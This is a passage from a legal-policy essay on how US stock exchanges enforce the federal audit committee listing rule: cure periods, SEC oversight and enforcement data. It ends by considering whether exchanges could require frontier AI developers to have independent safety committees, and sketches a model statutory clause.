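| Member resigns | January 28, 2027 |
| Cure period ends and staff issue the determination | January 28, 2028 |
| Last day to request a hearing | February 4, 2028 |
| Hearing, if Nasdaq meets its 45-day target | March 20, 2028 |
| Panel grants an exception | April 3, 2028 |
| Last day to appeal | April 18, 2028 |
| Panel's exception ends, at the latest | July 26, 2028 |
| Council's exception ends, at the latest | January 22, 2029 |

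The company gets 365 days from the cure period and 360 from the exceptions. As the rules are written, it could trade on Nasdaq for 725 days with two audit committee members instead of the required three.

Few companies could get that far. The resignation would have to come just after an annual meeting, because the cure period is usually shorter when the next meeting comes sooner. The panel and the Council would both have to grant the maximum time to a company that had failed to find one director in a year, and the Council would have to decide before the panel's exception ran out. The calculation also assumes only one cure period. If a member who had lost independence stepped down just before the deadline, the vacancy might start another 180 days, which would take the total past 900.

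In 2024 Nasdaq proposed removing the Council's power to grant exceptions, a change that would have shortened the longest possible process to 545 days. The rulebook still included that power in August 2026.

A vacancy breaches only Nasdaq's own rule, so Nasdaq can allow as much time as it likes to fill it. It is less clear whether an exception can cover a breach of the federal minimum, such as a member who takes consulting fees. The wording of Nasdaq's rules suggests that it can. They let the panel grant an exception to "the continued listing standards" without excluding Rule 10A-3, which they do exclude a few lines later when dealing with reprimand letters. The SEC's general approval of the exchanges' hearings and appeals in 2003 also supports this reading.

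But Rule 10A-3 lets a member who loses independence through no fault of his own stay on the committee for at most a year. That limit would have little effect if a panel could then let him stay for another 360 days. A cautious panel would probably insist that he leave the committee, which would end the federal breach and leave an ordinary vacancy.

The route that begins with a plan is shorter. In the earlier example of a member who accepts a consulting fee, the staff's longest extension ends on August 16, 2027. If the staff issue their determination that day, the Council's longest exception would end on August 10, 2028, which is 540 days after the notice. This applies only if the Council can grant exceptions for breaches of federal requirements.

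### The NYSE, the SEC and the courts

The NYSE's general procedure gives a company up to 18 months to return to compliance with the exchange's continued listing criteria, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Instituting Proceedings* (2025). The exchange notifies the company that it has fallen below the criteria, and a US company then has 45 days to submit a plan with quarterly milestones. If the exchange accepts the plan, it checks progress every quarter and can start delisting early if the company falls behind. A company that still falls short after 18 months faces prompt suspension and delisting under section 804 of the NYSE manual.

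The exchange may also choose to use this procedure when a company violates its listing agreement. It would probably treat an uncorrected audit committee breach as such a violation, although the federal limit on blameless members would still apply.

Under section 804, a company generally has ten business days to ask the exchange for an internal review, according to the law firm Daeryun Law. The firm warns that the shares may stop trading even if the company asks for a review.

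The Exchange Act limits how much exchanges can shorten these procedures, because it requires their rules to provide a fair procedure for denying anyone access to their services. In 2024 the NYSE proposed to stop reviewing plans from companies that owed it fees, and to delist them if they did not pay. The SEC opened proceedings on the proposal in January 2025. It doubted that the NYSE had justified treating these companies more harshly than others that were behind on their fees.

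After the exchange's own review, a company can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. It has little chance if the breach is plain, such as having only two members on an audit committee that must have three. Under section 19(f) of the Exchange Act, the SEC generally has to dismiss the challenge if the exchange had its facts right, followed its own rules, and applied them consistently with the Act's purposes.

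Some companies challenge a delisting in state court. Law360's *Nasdaq Sued Over Delisting Of Social Media Co* reports that a company promoting itself as an alternative to TikTok asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to order Nasdaq to relist its shares while it contested the delisting.

### No lesser penalty

Nasdaq can close some governance cases with a public reprimand letter. It first considers whether the breach was inadvertent, whether it hurt shareholders, whether the company has corrected it, whether the company relied on an independent adviser, and whether there is a pattern of violations. But Nasdaq's rules bar its staff, Hearings Panel, Listing Council and board from issuing a letter when the company has broken a standard that Rule 10A-3 requires. This ban was already in a version of the rules that the SEC (2005) published.

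The ban follows from the statute. Congress required the exchanges to prohibit the listing of noncompliant companies, so an exchange that sent a letter and left the company listed would not meet that requirement.

Oddly, a company that has corrected its breach seems to face no penalty from Nasdaq, apart from any publicity, however serious the breach was. Suppose an audit committee member at one company earned $5,000 for a weekend of advice, and nobody thought to check whether the fee was allowed. Another company secretly paid its committee chair $500,000 a year for three years. If both companies remove the director as soon as Nasdaq finds out, both comply again, so Nasdaq has no reason to delist either one for the breach and cannot reprimand them. The second company may well have misled its shareholders about the chair's independence, and the SEC could sue over that, but it would be enforcing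 disclosure law rather than the listing standard.

If the second company had broken only one of Nasdaq's additional requirements, Nasdaq could have reprimanded it even after it complied. The ban was presumably meant to make the federal standard stricter, but it makes the standard more lenient for breaches that companies have already corrected.

Nasdaq has few ways to treat a serious breach differently from a minor one except by varying the time it allows for correction. The staff can refuse a plan from a company that acted in bad faith, and a panel can grant 30 days instead of 180. But extra time favors the company over its shareholders, who are left with a defective audit committee for longer. A fine or a reprimand could punish the company without prolonging the breach.

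### Rules that allow less time

The exchanges have set stricter timetables for other breaches. One applies to breaches of the NYSE's rule on recovering executives' pay, which Congress required, as it did the audit committee rules. Under section 802.01F of its manual, the NYSE gives a company six months from the date of the breach to correct it and may add up to six more. It can also shorten or refuse these periods. It must stop trading the company's securities if the breach continues twelve months after the exchange sent its notice, and the company cannot use the general procedure to ask for 18 months instead.

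This design still lets the exchange treat companies differently, but it sets a firm limit on the total time. A company also cannot extend the first six months by reporting late, because that period starts at the breach.

Nasdaq must enforce the same federal pay-recovery requirement, but it uses its ordinary procedure. A company can submit a plan and receive up to 180 days from the notice, followed by up to 360 days from the determination. The maximum time Nasdaq allows is therefore about six months longer than the NYSE's, which suggests that neither Congress nor the SEC set either limit.

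Nasdaq has proposed a rule that would let it act much faster against companies with very low market values. Every listed company's securities would have to be worth at least $5 million in total. If their value stayed below that for 30 consecutive business days, the staff would issue a delisting determination with no cure period. A hearing request would not delay the suspension of trading, and the hearing panel could reverse the decision only if the staff had made an error. Otherwise, the panel could give the company up to 180 days to show that it met all the requirements for a new listing.

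| Breach | Time before a delisting determination | Does trading continue during a hearing? | Longest time on the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee vacancy, Nasdaq | Up to a year from the vacancy | Ordinarily | 725 days from the vacancy |
| Pay recovery, Nasdaq | Up to 180 days from the notice | Ordinarily | 540 days from the notice |
| Pay recovery, NYSE | Six months, plus up to six more | Not beyond the twelve-month limit | Twelve months from the notice |
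| Value under $5 million, Nasdaq (not in force) | 30 business days | No | Little more than 30 business days |

Nasdaq (2026) argued that such a low value shows that investors have identified severe problems, which a company is unlikely to fix during a cure period. Opponents included small listed companies and law firms. One commenter submitted a study finding that many companies that fell below $5 million later recovered, according to Goodwin's *SEC Approves Nasdaq’s New $5 Million Market Value Continued Listing Requirement* (2026). Others feared that manipulators would push a share price down to get the company delisted. Nasdaq answered that manipulation is already illegal and that other price-based standards carry the same risk. It partly accepted the argument about recovery and added the 180-day exception, which its first proposal lacked.

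The SEC's staff approved the rule on July 22, 2026. A week later, the listed company Cemtrex and the Small Public Company Coalition gave notice that they would ask the full Commission to review the approval. Their notices automatically suspended the rule, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Nasdaq’s $5 Million MVLS Rule Automatically Stayed After Petitions for SEC Review* (2026). The Commission has no deadline and appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. It must weigh more than 40 comment letters and competing analyses of how often such companies recover, according to Glaser Weil's *Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Rule Stayed Pending Full Commission Review* (2026).

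In August 2026 the SEC approved a similar rule at NYSE American, a sister exchange of the NYSE, under which a single closing price below $0.25 triggers immediate suspension. The rule takes effect only in July 2027, to give companies time to raise their share prices (Pryor Cashman, *NYSE American’s Proposed $0.25 Floor Price Approved By SEC*, 2026).

These timetables are hard to justify by how quickly a company can fix the problem. A board can often fill an audit committee seat within a few months and can remove a consultant from the committee in a day, but it cannot make investors value the company more highly. Yet a company with a vacant seat may get a year, while one with a low market value would get 30 business days. Nasdaq would reply that a cure period is wasted on a company that cannot recover. That may be right, but it does not explain why a company that can correct a breach quickly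 should have so long to do it.

### Who bears the cost of delisting

Delisting mainly harms the shareholders, who did not choose the consultant and whom the audit committee is supposed to protect. They can lose money even if the business is as sound as before, because their shares become harder to sell. A breach involving a $5,000 fee could cost shareholders in a $2 billion company $170 million in a day if the price fell by the 8.5 percent estimated in the 1990 study of delistings.

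That estimate is only a rough guide to what would happen after an audit committee breach. Delisting often comes with bad news about a company's business, which would not be the case for a healthy company delisted over its audit committee. But investors might take its refusal to appoint an independent director as a sign that something was wrong with its accounts.

Delisting is damaging partly because many institutional funds have policies against holding unlisted shares and so have to sell, according to the Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Approves A Hard $5 Million Market Value Floor For Continued Listing* (2026). A delisted company also has to offer new shares at a larger discount, which costs its existing shareholders more.

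Supporters of Nasdaq's $5 million rule think critics exaggerate these effects. The Security Traders Association told the SEC that over-the-counter trading is not a death sentence for viable businesses. OTC Markets Group agreed, though it runs the market most of these companies would move to. Nasdaq added that some companies it had suspended during a review had complied and returned to the exchange. A company can therefore survive a suspension, but shareholders who sold in the meantime may still have lost money.

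The SEC has long accepted that delisting hurts shareholders. But in a 1975 case about Tassaway, quoted in Nasdaq's filing, it held that "primary emphasis must be placed on the interests of prospective future investors", who are entitled to assume that a listed company meets the exchange's standards. This argument is weaker when the company has announced its audit committee breach, because anyone who buys the shares afterward can find out about it, though it is stronger for investors who buy through index funds and never read the announcement.

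A better defense of delisting is that the threat usually secures compliance, so an exchange rarely has to carry it out. If delisting would cost shareholders $170 million, the board will normally replace one director instead. The shareholders then get an independent committee and lose nothing, and this should happen more reliably the more expensive delisting is. On this view, the studies of delisted companies show how strong the threat is, but they do not measure what the rule costs shareholders at the many companies that comply.

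The argument is sound for most companies, but only if the board believes the exchange would delist the company. An exchange has good reason to hesitate before imposing such a large loss on shareholders over a small breach, and the threat of a reprimand letter would be more credible.

The threat of delisting also works only if the people who control the board want to keep the listing. A founder with 60 percent of the votes may not plan to sell shares or raise money, and may be tired of outside directors. Instead of waiting for Nasdaq to act, the company can file Form 25 itself after giving ten days' notice, as long as it complies with state law and announces its reasons, including any listing standard it knows it has failed. The founder would then be free of Rule 10A-3, and the other shareholders would hold shares that are harder to sell.

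## Whether the exchanges enforce the mandate, and who supervises them

Whether boards take the threat of delisting seriously depends largely on the exchanges, which have a good deal of freedom to decide how hard they look for breaches and how long they give companies to fix them. The SEC is responsible for seeing that the exchanges do not abuse this freedom.

### The SEC's powers over an exchange

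Section 19(g) of the Exchange Act requires every exchange to comply with the Act, the SEC's rules and its own rules. It also requires exchanges to enforce compliance by their members and the people associated with them, but the text in the U.S. Code does not mention listed companies. An exchange's duty to act against a company with a defective audit committee therefore comes from its duty to follow its own rules, because Rule 10A-3 requires those rules to prohibit the company's listing.

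Exchanges can easily satisfy their duty under Section 19(g). Nasdaq's rules let its staff and panels grant long extensions, so a company can stay noncompliant for many months without Nasdaq breaking any rule. Section 19(g) also sets no standard for how hard an exchange must look for unreported breaches.

If an exchange breaks its rules, section 19(h) lets the SEC censure it, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months, or revoke the registration. The SEC must first give the exchange notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It can also censure or remove an exchange's officers and directors for willful violations. Suspending the NYSE would shut a market used by thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong, so if the exchange failed to enforce the audit committee rules against a few companies, the SEC would probably censure it or limit its activities instead.

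The SEC can also seek financial penalties from an exchange. In 2013 Nasdaq agreed to pay $10 million to settle charges that it had broken its own rules, and therefore section 19(g), in its handling of Facebook's first day of trading. That failure was visible to the whole market, while leniency toward a company with only two audit committee members would attract far less attention. The SEC does not appear to have brought a similar case over Rule 10A-3.

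Section 19(c), the power at issue in *Business Roundtable*, lets the SEC rewrite an exchange's rules. To do so, the SEC must publish the text and its reasons, let interested people make their case orally, keep a transcript, and explain its conclusions on any disputed facts. According to *Securities Markets* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, SEC officials said they rarely used this power because the procedure was slow, they had to consider the court's decision, and they preferred persuasion.

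The SEC would have a stronger legal basis for amending exchange rules on audit committees than it had for voting rights. Section 19(c) lets the SEC amend an exchange's rules to bring them into line with the Act, which now contains the audit committee requirements. However, this power is of little use against an exchange that has good rules but applies them weakly, because it only changes the text of the rules.

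### Inspections

The SEC relies mostly on inspections to find out how exchanges apply their rules. GAO reviewed inspections of the three largest markets' listing programs from 1997 to 2003. At one exchange, inspectors found excessive delays in delisting, and one company stayed listed for about two years while out of compliance. At another, two companies had been listed for at least three years without meeting the exchange's standards.

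The SEC's chairman said that a third of the American Stock Exchange's new listings did not meet the exchange's own equity standards, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2001). The exchange had treated the standards as guidelines, but after an SEC inspection in 2001 it made them mandatory and set firm time limits for correcting breaches. The SEC's inspectors reported in 2003 that the NYSE had substantially improved its program since their first report in 1998.

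The SEC can therefore change an exchange's behavior without using its formal powers, at least when it inspects the exchange. But its inspectors told GAO that, as far as they knew, they had never asked for an exchange's internal reviews when inspecting its listing program. They feared that asking routinely would discourage employees from being candid with the exchange's reviewers. Inspectors general at two other federal bodies told GAO that they routinely used such reviews.

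GAO also urged the SEC to promptly inspect how the exchanges were enforcing their new governance standards. The SEC does not normally publish its inspection reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well the exchanges have enforced them since.

Under section 19(d), the SEC can also review an exchange's decision to deny a company access, either at the company's request or on its own initiative. Section 19(d) does not cover a decision to leave a company listed, because that denies nobody access, so a shareholder who thinks the exchange has been too patient has nothing to appeal. This gives an exchange more reason to avoid being too harsh than too lenient.

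### Policing companies that pay fees

The NYSE and Nasdaq, once owned by their members, are now part of for-profit groups with their own shareholders, and both earn fees from the companies they regulate. An exchange that delists a company loses that company's annual listing fee and some trading business. Min and Jin argue in a law review article that this dual role calls into question the exchanges' incentive to act against listed companies. Roberta Karmel, a former SEC commissioner, and Jonathan Macey and Maureen O'Hara, who worked on the 2008 study of delisted companies, raised related doubts as the exchanges were becoming for-profit companies.

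GAO's report contains some evidence for this view. SEC staff wanted exchanges to mark the ticker symbols of noncompliant companies. On its market for small firms, Nasdaq already marked companies that a hearing panel had allowed to stay listed despite failing a numerical standard. It did not mark such companies on its main market because, its officials said, doing so would have put that market at a competitive disadvantage to the NYSE, which did not mark noncompliant companies until 2003. When the NYSE began sending out a warning indicator, SEC inspectors suggested that it could require data vendors by contract to display it. The NYSE called this impractical, partly because the vendors were its customers.

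Nasdaq's treatment of low-priced stocks is a more substantial example. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, it stopped enforcing its minimum share price for three months, which helped at least 509 companies, about 11 percent of its listings. It then gave its smallest companies more time to raise their share prices. The limit had been 90 days, and by the end of 2003 it was as much as two years. The SEC approved the last extension but warned that suspending a standard for too long could compromise investor protection.

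The first of these steps was well justified because prices had fallen across the market and many companies could expect to recover. The later ones look more like attempts by a business to keep its customers, though Nasdaq offered the longest periods only to companies that met its other standards for new listings.

Defenders of the exchanges can argue that protecting their reputation gives them a reason to enforce the rules. Companies pay for a listing partly because investors trust it, so a listing on an exchange known for sheltering frauds would be worth less. Both exchanges also separate their regulatory staff from the people who compete for listings, and outside panels hear Nasdaq's delisting cases. Rule 10A-3 further reduces the conflict of interest because it stops a company from escaping the requirements by moving to a more lenient American exchange.

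Concern for its reputation probably motivates an exchange most to enforce the rule against small, failing companies, which pay relatively little and can embarrass it. Nasdaq's recent attempt to remove companies worth less than $5 million fits this pattern. The conflict of interest is more serious when a large, profitable company has a defect in its audit committee that outsiders cannot see. The exchange would lose a valuable customer if it delisted the company, while tolerating the defect would hurt its reputation only if the accounts later turned out to be false and investors blamed the exchange.

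Concern for investors, as well as money, can make an exchange hesitate to delist a company. In 2003 officials at the NYSE and the American Stock Exchange told GAO that delisting could seem more harmful to investors than the breach itself, so both exchanges wanted the power to issue public reprimand letters. Nasdaq has since adopted such letters, but it opposed them at the time because its officials did not want companies to break governance rules knowingly, expecting nothing worse than a letter.

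### What an exchange can check

The exchanges told GAO that they could not independently verify compliance with every governance standard. They relied partly on companies' certifications and also searched proxy statements and the financial press for signs of noncompliance, with some help from automated systems. For instance, the NYSE checked whether any managers sat on the audit committee, and Nasdaq looked for payments to directors that would make them ineligible.

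Exchanges seem to notice audit committee vacancies. *Warning*, a note to companies from the law firm Cooley, describes a client that announced a committee member's resignation on Form 8-K without saying how it would fill the seat. Nasdaq called to ask, although the company was already appointing a successor. The firm concluded that Nasdaq was reviewing these forms for possible breaches and sending deficiency letters without warning.

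SEC inspectors told GAO that exchanges could use public filings to check whether audit committee members met the new independence standards. That seems too optimistic, because a filing can include only the ties the company knows about and chooses to disclose. The inspectors were more doubtful that filings could show whether a committee was really overseeing the auditor. They suggested that exchanges read meeting agendas and minutes at a sample of companies. This would be a sensible addition to the yearly certificates, and at a few dozen companies a year it need not cost much.

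Compliance with the listing standards does not prove that audit committees do their job well. The accounting professors Kim and Klein studied the stricter audit committee rule of 1999 and found no evidence that it had raised companies' market value or improved their financial reporting. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2017), they also found no significantly abnormal share returns at companies whose committees had fallen short of the standard. An exchange can enforce Rule 10A-3 faithfully and still list companies with passive committees, because the rule gives it no ground for delisting a company whose directors are independent but ask poor questions.

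### Counting breaches

There seems to be no good public count of how many companies receive deficiency notices about their audit committees, how many correct the problem, and how many lose their listings over it. The best figures on outcomes, which GAO obtained from the three largest markets, are for 2003 and cover only numerical standards such as minimum share price.

| Market | Noncompliant at some point in 2003 | Compliant by year-end | Listed but still noncompliant | Delisted |
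|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Stock Exchange | 94 | 22 (23%) | 32 (34%) | 40 (43%) |
| Nasdaq | 617 | 381 (62%) | 45 (7%) | 191 (31%) |
| NYSE | 68 | 13 (19%) | 15 (22%) | 40 (59%) |
| Total | 779 | 416 (53%) | 92 (12%) | 271 (35%) |

About a third of these companies had lost their listings by the end of the year, so the exchanges do remove companies, although some may have left for other reasons, such as a merger. Nasdaq's high recovery rate was probably due partly to the strong rise in the stock market in 2003, because 79 percent of its noncompliant companies had a problem with their share price. These figures are weak evidence about audit committee breaches, which are easier to correct and so probably lead to more cures and fewer delistings.

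Min and Jin collected data by hand on 838 enforcement actions that exchanges took in 2019, in what they describe as the first study of its kind. They found that exchanges mostly detected failures to meet mechanical criteria, such as the minimum share price. An exchange can check a share price every day without asking the company, but it cannot check a director's private ties that way.

*Delisting Notices* (Dunshee, 2025) reports a more recent analysis, by Olga Usvyatsky, of the reasons companies gave on Form 8-K. The analysis suggests that delisting notices about boards are rare.

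| Reason | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Share price, market value or financial condition | About 56% |
| Late reports to the SEC | About 21% |
| Voluntary withdrawals, mostly because of mergers | About 16% |
| Public-interest concerns and problems at shell companies | 5.1% |
| Governance and shareholder rights | 4.5% |

The governance cases include failures to hold an annual meeting (1.8 percent of all cases), deficient boards (1.4 percent) and failures to adopt a pay-recovery policy (0.6 percent). Audit committee breaches presumably fall mainly under deficient boards. Excluding voluntary withdrawals, only about one notice in sixty concerned the makeup of a board. Dunshee does not give the number of companies, so these percentages cannot be converted into counts.

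Delistings are easier to count than notices, because each one requires a Form 25. The data service edgar.tools counted 917 of these forms filed by exchanges between July 2025 and June 2026. It classified 15 percent, or roughly 140, as delistings an exchange started because a company was in distress. The rest were routine, such as those for mergers and matured bonds. The count does not separate out audit committee cases.

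Even a list of delisted companies with audit committee breaches would need careful reading, because the breach may have had little to do with the delisting. Bruush Oral Care, a toothbrush company, lost an audit committee member in April 2023 and had not corrected the breach when its cure period ended a year later. According to the company notice on CapEdge (2024), a Nasdaq panel was already due to hear its case that month because of other deficiencies, and the audit committee breach was added to them.

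The exchanges' lists of noncompliant companies can show who is in breach today and of which standard, but they are much less useful for measuring enforcement over time because companies drop off once they comply. The NYSE's list had 15 companies at the end of 2003, although 68 had been noncompliant at some point that year. A proper count would require saving the lists regularly, or searching years of Form 8-K filings, and then following each company to see what happened. This would be tedious but feasible, so it is a little surprising that neither the SEC nor the exchanges publish the results.

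The low number of board cases may mean that most companies comply, which is plausible because delisting would hurt them more than complying does, or that the exchanges are missing breaches. Both are probably true to some extent. Companies have little to gain by leaving a seat empty, so most probably have three members on the committee, but there is much less reason to be confident that those members receive no undisclosed fees.

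### When a director hides a tie

The SEC is better able than an exchange to uncover private ties, because it can compel people to produce documents and testify. But it generally cannot charge a company with violating the audit committee standards, since Rule 10A-3 addresses them to the exchanges. To bring a case, it usually has to find a false or missing disclosure, such as a proxy statement that describes a director as independent when he is not.

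The SEC proceeded this way against James Craigie, a former chief executive of Church & Dwight, an NYSE-listed consumer goods maker, where he served as an independent director from 2019 to 2023. The SEC's *James R. Craigie* (2024), the agency's announcement of the case, alleges that from January 2020 he had a close friendship with one of the company's executives and hid it from the board. The two men and their spouses often vacationed together, and Craigie spent more than $100,000 on the executive's travel. When the board began planning for a new chief executive, Craigie allegedly passed confidential details to his friend and tried to improve the friend's chances of getting the job later.

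The SEC sued Craigie in September 2024 under section 14(a) of the Exchange Act and Rule 14a-9, which prohibit misleading proxy statements, because his silence had caused the company to tell its shareholders that he was independent. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to pay $175,000 and accept a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director, subject to court approval.

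The SEC did not charge a violation of Rule 10A-3, and the friendship would not have breached that rule even if Craigie had been on the audit committee. The rule forbids committee members from taking fees from the company or controlling it, but Craigie was giving money to an executive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cooley Discusses SEC Charges Against Director* points out that friendship was also not among the relationships that the NYSE's rules specifically list. The friendship mattered because the NYSE also requires the board to consider whether a director has any other material relationship with the company. Once Church & Dwight's board learned of the friendship, it decided that Craigie was not independent.

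The case suggests that directors who hide their ties run some risk of punishment, but it also shows how much an exchange can miss. The board did not know about the friendship for about three years, so the NYSE had almost no chance of finding it in the company's filings. The penalty fell on the director who had concealed the tie, which seems fairer than delisting the company and harming its shareholders.

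### Why investors cannot sue over a listing rule

Shareholders have the most to lose from a weak audit committee, but courts have generally refused to let them sue over the breach of a listing standard itself. The threat of a class action over audit committee violations is therefore mostly indirect, although Kim and Klein, as quoted by CPA Practice Advisor, thought that companies violating the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements would face class actions as well as SEC enforcement.

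Investors generally cannot sue a company for breaking exchange rules, mainly because no statute gives them that right. Since *Touche Ross v. Redington* in 1979, the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress intended to let private parties sue, and has been reluctant to infer that it did. In 1981 the federal appeals court in New York applied this approach to a claim by a pension fund that had sold its shares in Fluor, an engineering company, before Fluor announced a large contract. The fund argued that Fluor had broken the NYSE's rules on prompt disclosure. The court held that investors could not sue for a violation of those rules, although they could still sue for fraud.

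Congress ordered Rule 10A-3, and investors could argue that this makes it different, but Congress addressed its order to the SEC, which passed it to the exchanges. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about driving tests in Alabama, the Supreme Court found it especially hard to infer a private right to sue from a provision directed at regulatory agencies. A private lawsuit is therefore harder to justify than if Congress had placed the duty on companies for the benefit of their shareholders.

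According to Minton, one commenter in 2003 asked the SEC to add a clause to Rule 10A-3 saying that the rule was not a basis for private lawsuits and did not increase audit committee members' responsibilities under state law. The SEC did not add one.

Practical reasons support the courts' position. Exchanges write many of their standards voluntarily, and companies would press them to write weaker ones if every breach could lead to a class action. Some standards are also too vague to be a good basis for damages. But lawsuits would give investors a way to uncover breaches that neither the exchange nor the SEC has found, and the investors' lawyers would have a strong financial incentive to look.

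Suing the exchange is usually no easier. Courts have given exchanges immunity from damages when they act as regulators, including when they decide whether to delist a company, so an exchange is probably not liable for failing to police a company it lists. The immunity does not cover everything an exchange does as a business. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Atlanta allowed an investor who had lost money on WorldCom to proceed with a suit over Nasdaq's advertising, which he said had promoted the company's shares.

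Investors can still sue a company for misleading them about a director's independence. They have to show that the statement was false and important, and to recover damages they normally have to connect it to a loss. A director's $5,000 consulting fee will rarely move the share price on its own, so lawyers are more likely to take such a case after the accounts have turned out to be wrong and the audit committee has already failed.

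## What a gatekeeper needs, and whether stock exchanges could police AI safety committees

Congress used the exchanges as gatekeepers, third parties that can withhold something a firm needs and so can enforce a rule against it. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman worked out when this method makes sense. He was thinking mainly of the accountants, lawyers and underwriters who can stop a dubious sale of securities by refusing to work on it. He set four conditions:

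1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty the state can practically impose on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. Gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The first two conditions decide whether a gatekeeper is worth having. Audit committees meet the first only loosely, since Congress could have fined companies for having bad ones. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may meet it better. A fine deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a model that helped someone start an epidemic could do damage far beyond that amount. The second condition also seems to hold, because exchanges earn money from companies and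 traders, and most of the people an unsafe model could hurt are neither. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has proposed AI safety standards anyway, but only for companies that choose to list there.

### Six tests

Kraakman's other two conditions concern what the gatekeeper can do. Together with the mechanisms of Rule 10A-3, they suggest six tests for any gatekeeper Congress might appoint. The table applies these tests to the exchanges in their existing role.

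| Test | Exchanges and audit committees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm needs what the gatekeeper controls | Mostly pass | Most public companies want liquid shares, but a controlling founder may not care |
| The firm cannot easily go elsewhere | Partly pass | Every US exchange applies the federal minimum, but a company can leave the exchanges altogether |
| The gatekeeper can check compliance cheaply | Partly pass | Vacancies appear in public filings, and private payments do not |
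| The firm can cure a breach | Pass | A board can replace a director |
| The sanction is credible | Partly pass | Delisting costs shareholders so much that an exchange may hesitate over a small breach |
| Someone supervises the gatekeeper | Partly pass | The SEC approves the exchanges' rules and inspects them, but shareholders cannot appeal against leniency |

The exchanges fully pass only one test, yet most companies seem to have the committees the rule requires. This is probably because complying requires so little, often no more than replacing one director. The exchanges might be much worse at enforcing an expensive obligation, such as holding back a finished product.

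### A model clause

The simplest way to transfer the arrangement to AI would be a statute telling the SEC to make the exchanges refuse any AI developer that lacks an independent safety committee, meaning a board committee with authority over the release of models. It would have to be a statute, because a standard that an exchange proposed on its own could go the way of Nasdaq's diversity rules. A draft that follows the numbering of Rule 10A-3 might look like this:

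- (a)(1) and (2): The SEC must direct every national securities exchange and association to refuse or remove the securities of any issuer that is, or controls, a frontier AI developer and has no safety committee meeting paragraph (b).
- (a)(3): Exchanges must first give the issuer a chance to correct a breach. A member who loses independence for reasons outside his or her reasonable control may stay until the next annual meeting or for a year, whichever is shorter.
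- (a)(4): The issuer must promptly tell the exchange about any material breach that an executive officer learns of.
- (b)(1): Every member must be a director who takes no fee from the issuer except board pay and is not an affiliated person.
- (b)(2): The committee must decide whether the developer may release a new frontier model, and the people who test the model must report directly to the committee.
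- (b)(3): The committee must have procedures for complaints about safety, including anonymous ones from employees.
- (b)(4): The committee may hire outside evaluators, lawyers and other advisers without anyone's permission.
- (b)(5): The issuer must pay for the evaluators, the advisers and the computing time the committee needs for tests, in amounts the committee sets.

Someone would also have to define "frontier AI developer". The SEC has no particular expertise in this, so Congress should probably set a threshold itself, perhaps based on the computing power used in training.

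Copying the independence test would leave a large gap. Broadcom supplies Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. In November 2026 it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A Broadcom executive would probably still pass (b)(1), because selling equipment and lending money are not advisory services, and Broadcom's new shares carry no vote on general matters, so they do not suggest control. Nasdaq's own test would exclude the executive only if Anthropic's payments came to more than 5 percent of Broadcom's revenue. But someone whose employer sells more equipment when Anthropic grows faster is a poor choice to decide whether to delay a model. A sensible drafter would add a limit on commercial ties, which the SEC did not do in 2003.

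Clause (b)(2) is the hardest to write because it departs from the clause in Rule 10A-3 on which it is based. An audit committee hires an auditor to certify the accounts, and that auditor belongs to a licensed profession with detailed published standards. No comparable profession can yet certify that a model is safe to release, so the draft gives the release decision to the directors. A closer copy would put the committee in charge only of choosing, paying and hearing from the outside evaluators, and would leave the release decision with management. That version would be easier to enforce, since an exchange could ask to see a contract and a report. It would also be much weaker, because a chief executive could read an alarming report and release the model anyway.

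### What an exchange could check

| Question | What the exchange could look at | Could it tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the members independent? | Proxy statements and yearly certificates | Mostly, apart from hidden ties |
| Does the charter give the committee authority over releases? | The charter | Yes |
| Is there a complaints procedure? | The written procedure | Yes, though not whether employees trust it |
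| Does the committee have enough money? | Its budget and any requests management refused | Partly |
| Did the committee vote before a release? | Minutes | Yes, if it can demand them |
| Did the committee see the important test results? | Minutes and evaluators' reports | Rarely |
| Should the company have released the model? | The model | No |

Nasdaq's listing staff could handle the first few rows without new hires. The vote before a release is probably the most useful item, because it would be hard for a company to fake without the help of several directors. It would also be a new kind of check, close to the one SEC inspectors once suggested for audit committees.

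An exchange that looked only at a safety committee's budget would miss the financial pressure against pausing a launch, because the largest cost of a pause is the delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, including the computing bills that would continue and the promises to customers that the company would break. If a delay would leave the company short of cash, a committee with a generous budget for evaluators might still feel unable to say no.

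The problem in the last row matters most, and hiring more staff would not entirely solve it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, points out that a company's public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than its profits. Safety is also hard to measure. Experts who have read the same test results can disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, and an exchange would have no standard for settling the disagreement. A committee that approved every model after a ten-minute meeting would therefore continue to comply with the rule.

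Exchanges don't judge companies' accounts either, but auditors do, and the SEC and private plaintiffs can take legal action if the accounts turn out to be false. The listing rule is therefore one of several safeguards on accounts, while for AI models it might be the main one.

### A year to cure, a day to release

Suppose a company's safety committee votes against releasing a model and the chief executive releases it the next day. Under Nasdaq's ordinary procedure, the staff could give the company up to 180 days to comply, and a hearing could add months more.

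It isn't obvious what a cure would mean here. A company can correct false accounts by restating them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but cannot undo what people have already done with it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot withdraw the model, because anyone may have kept a copy.

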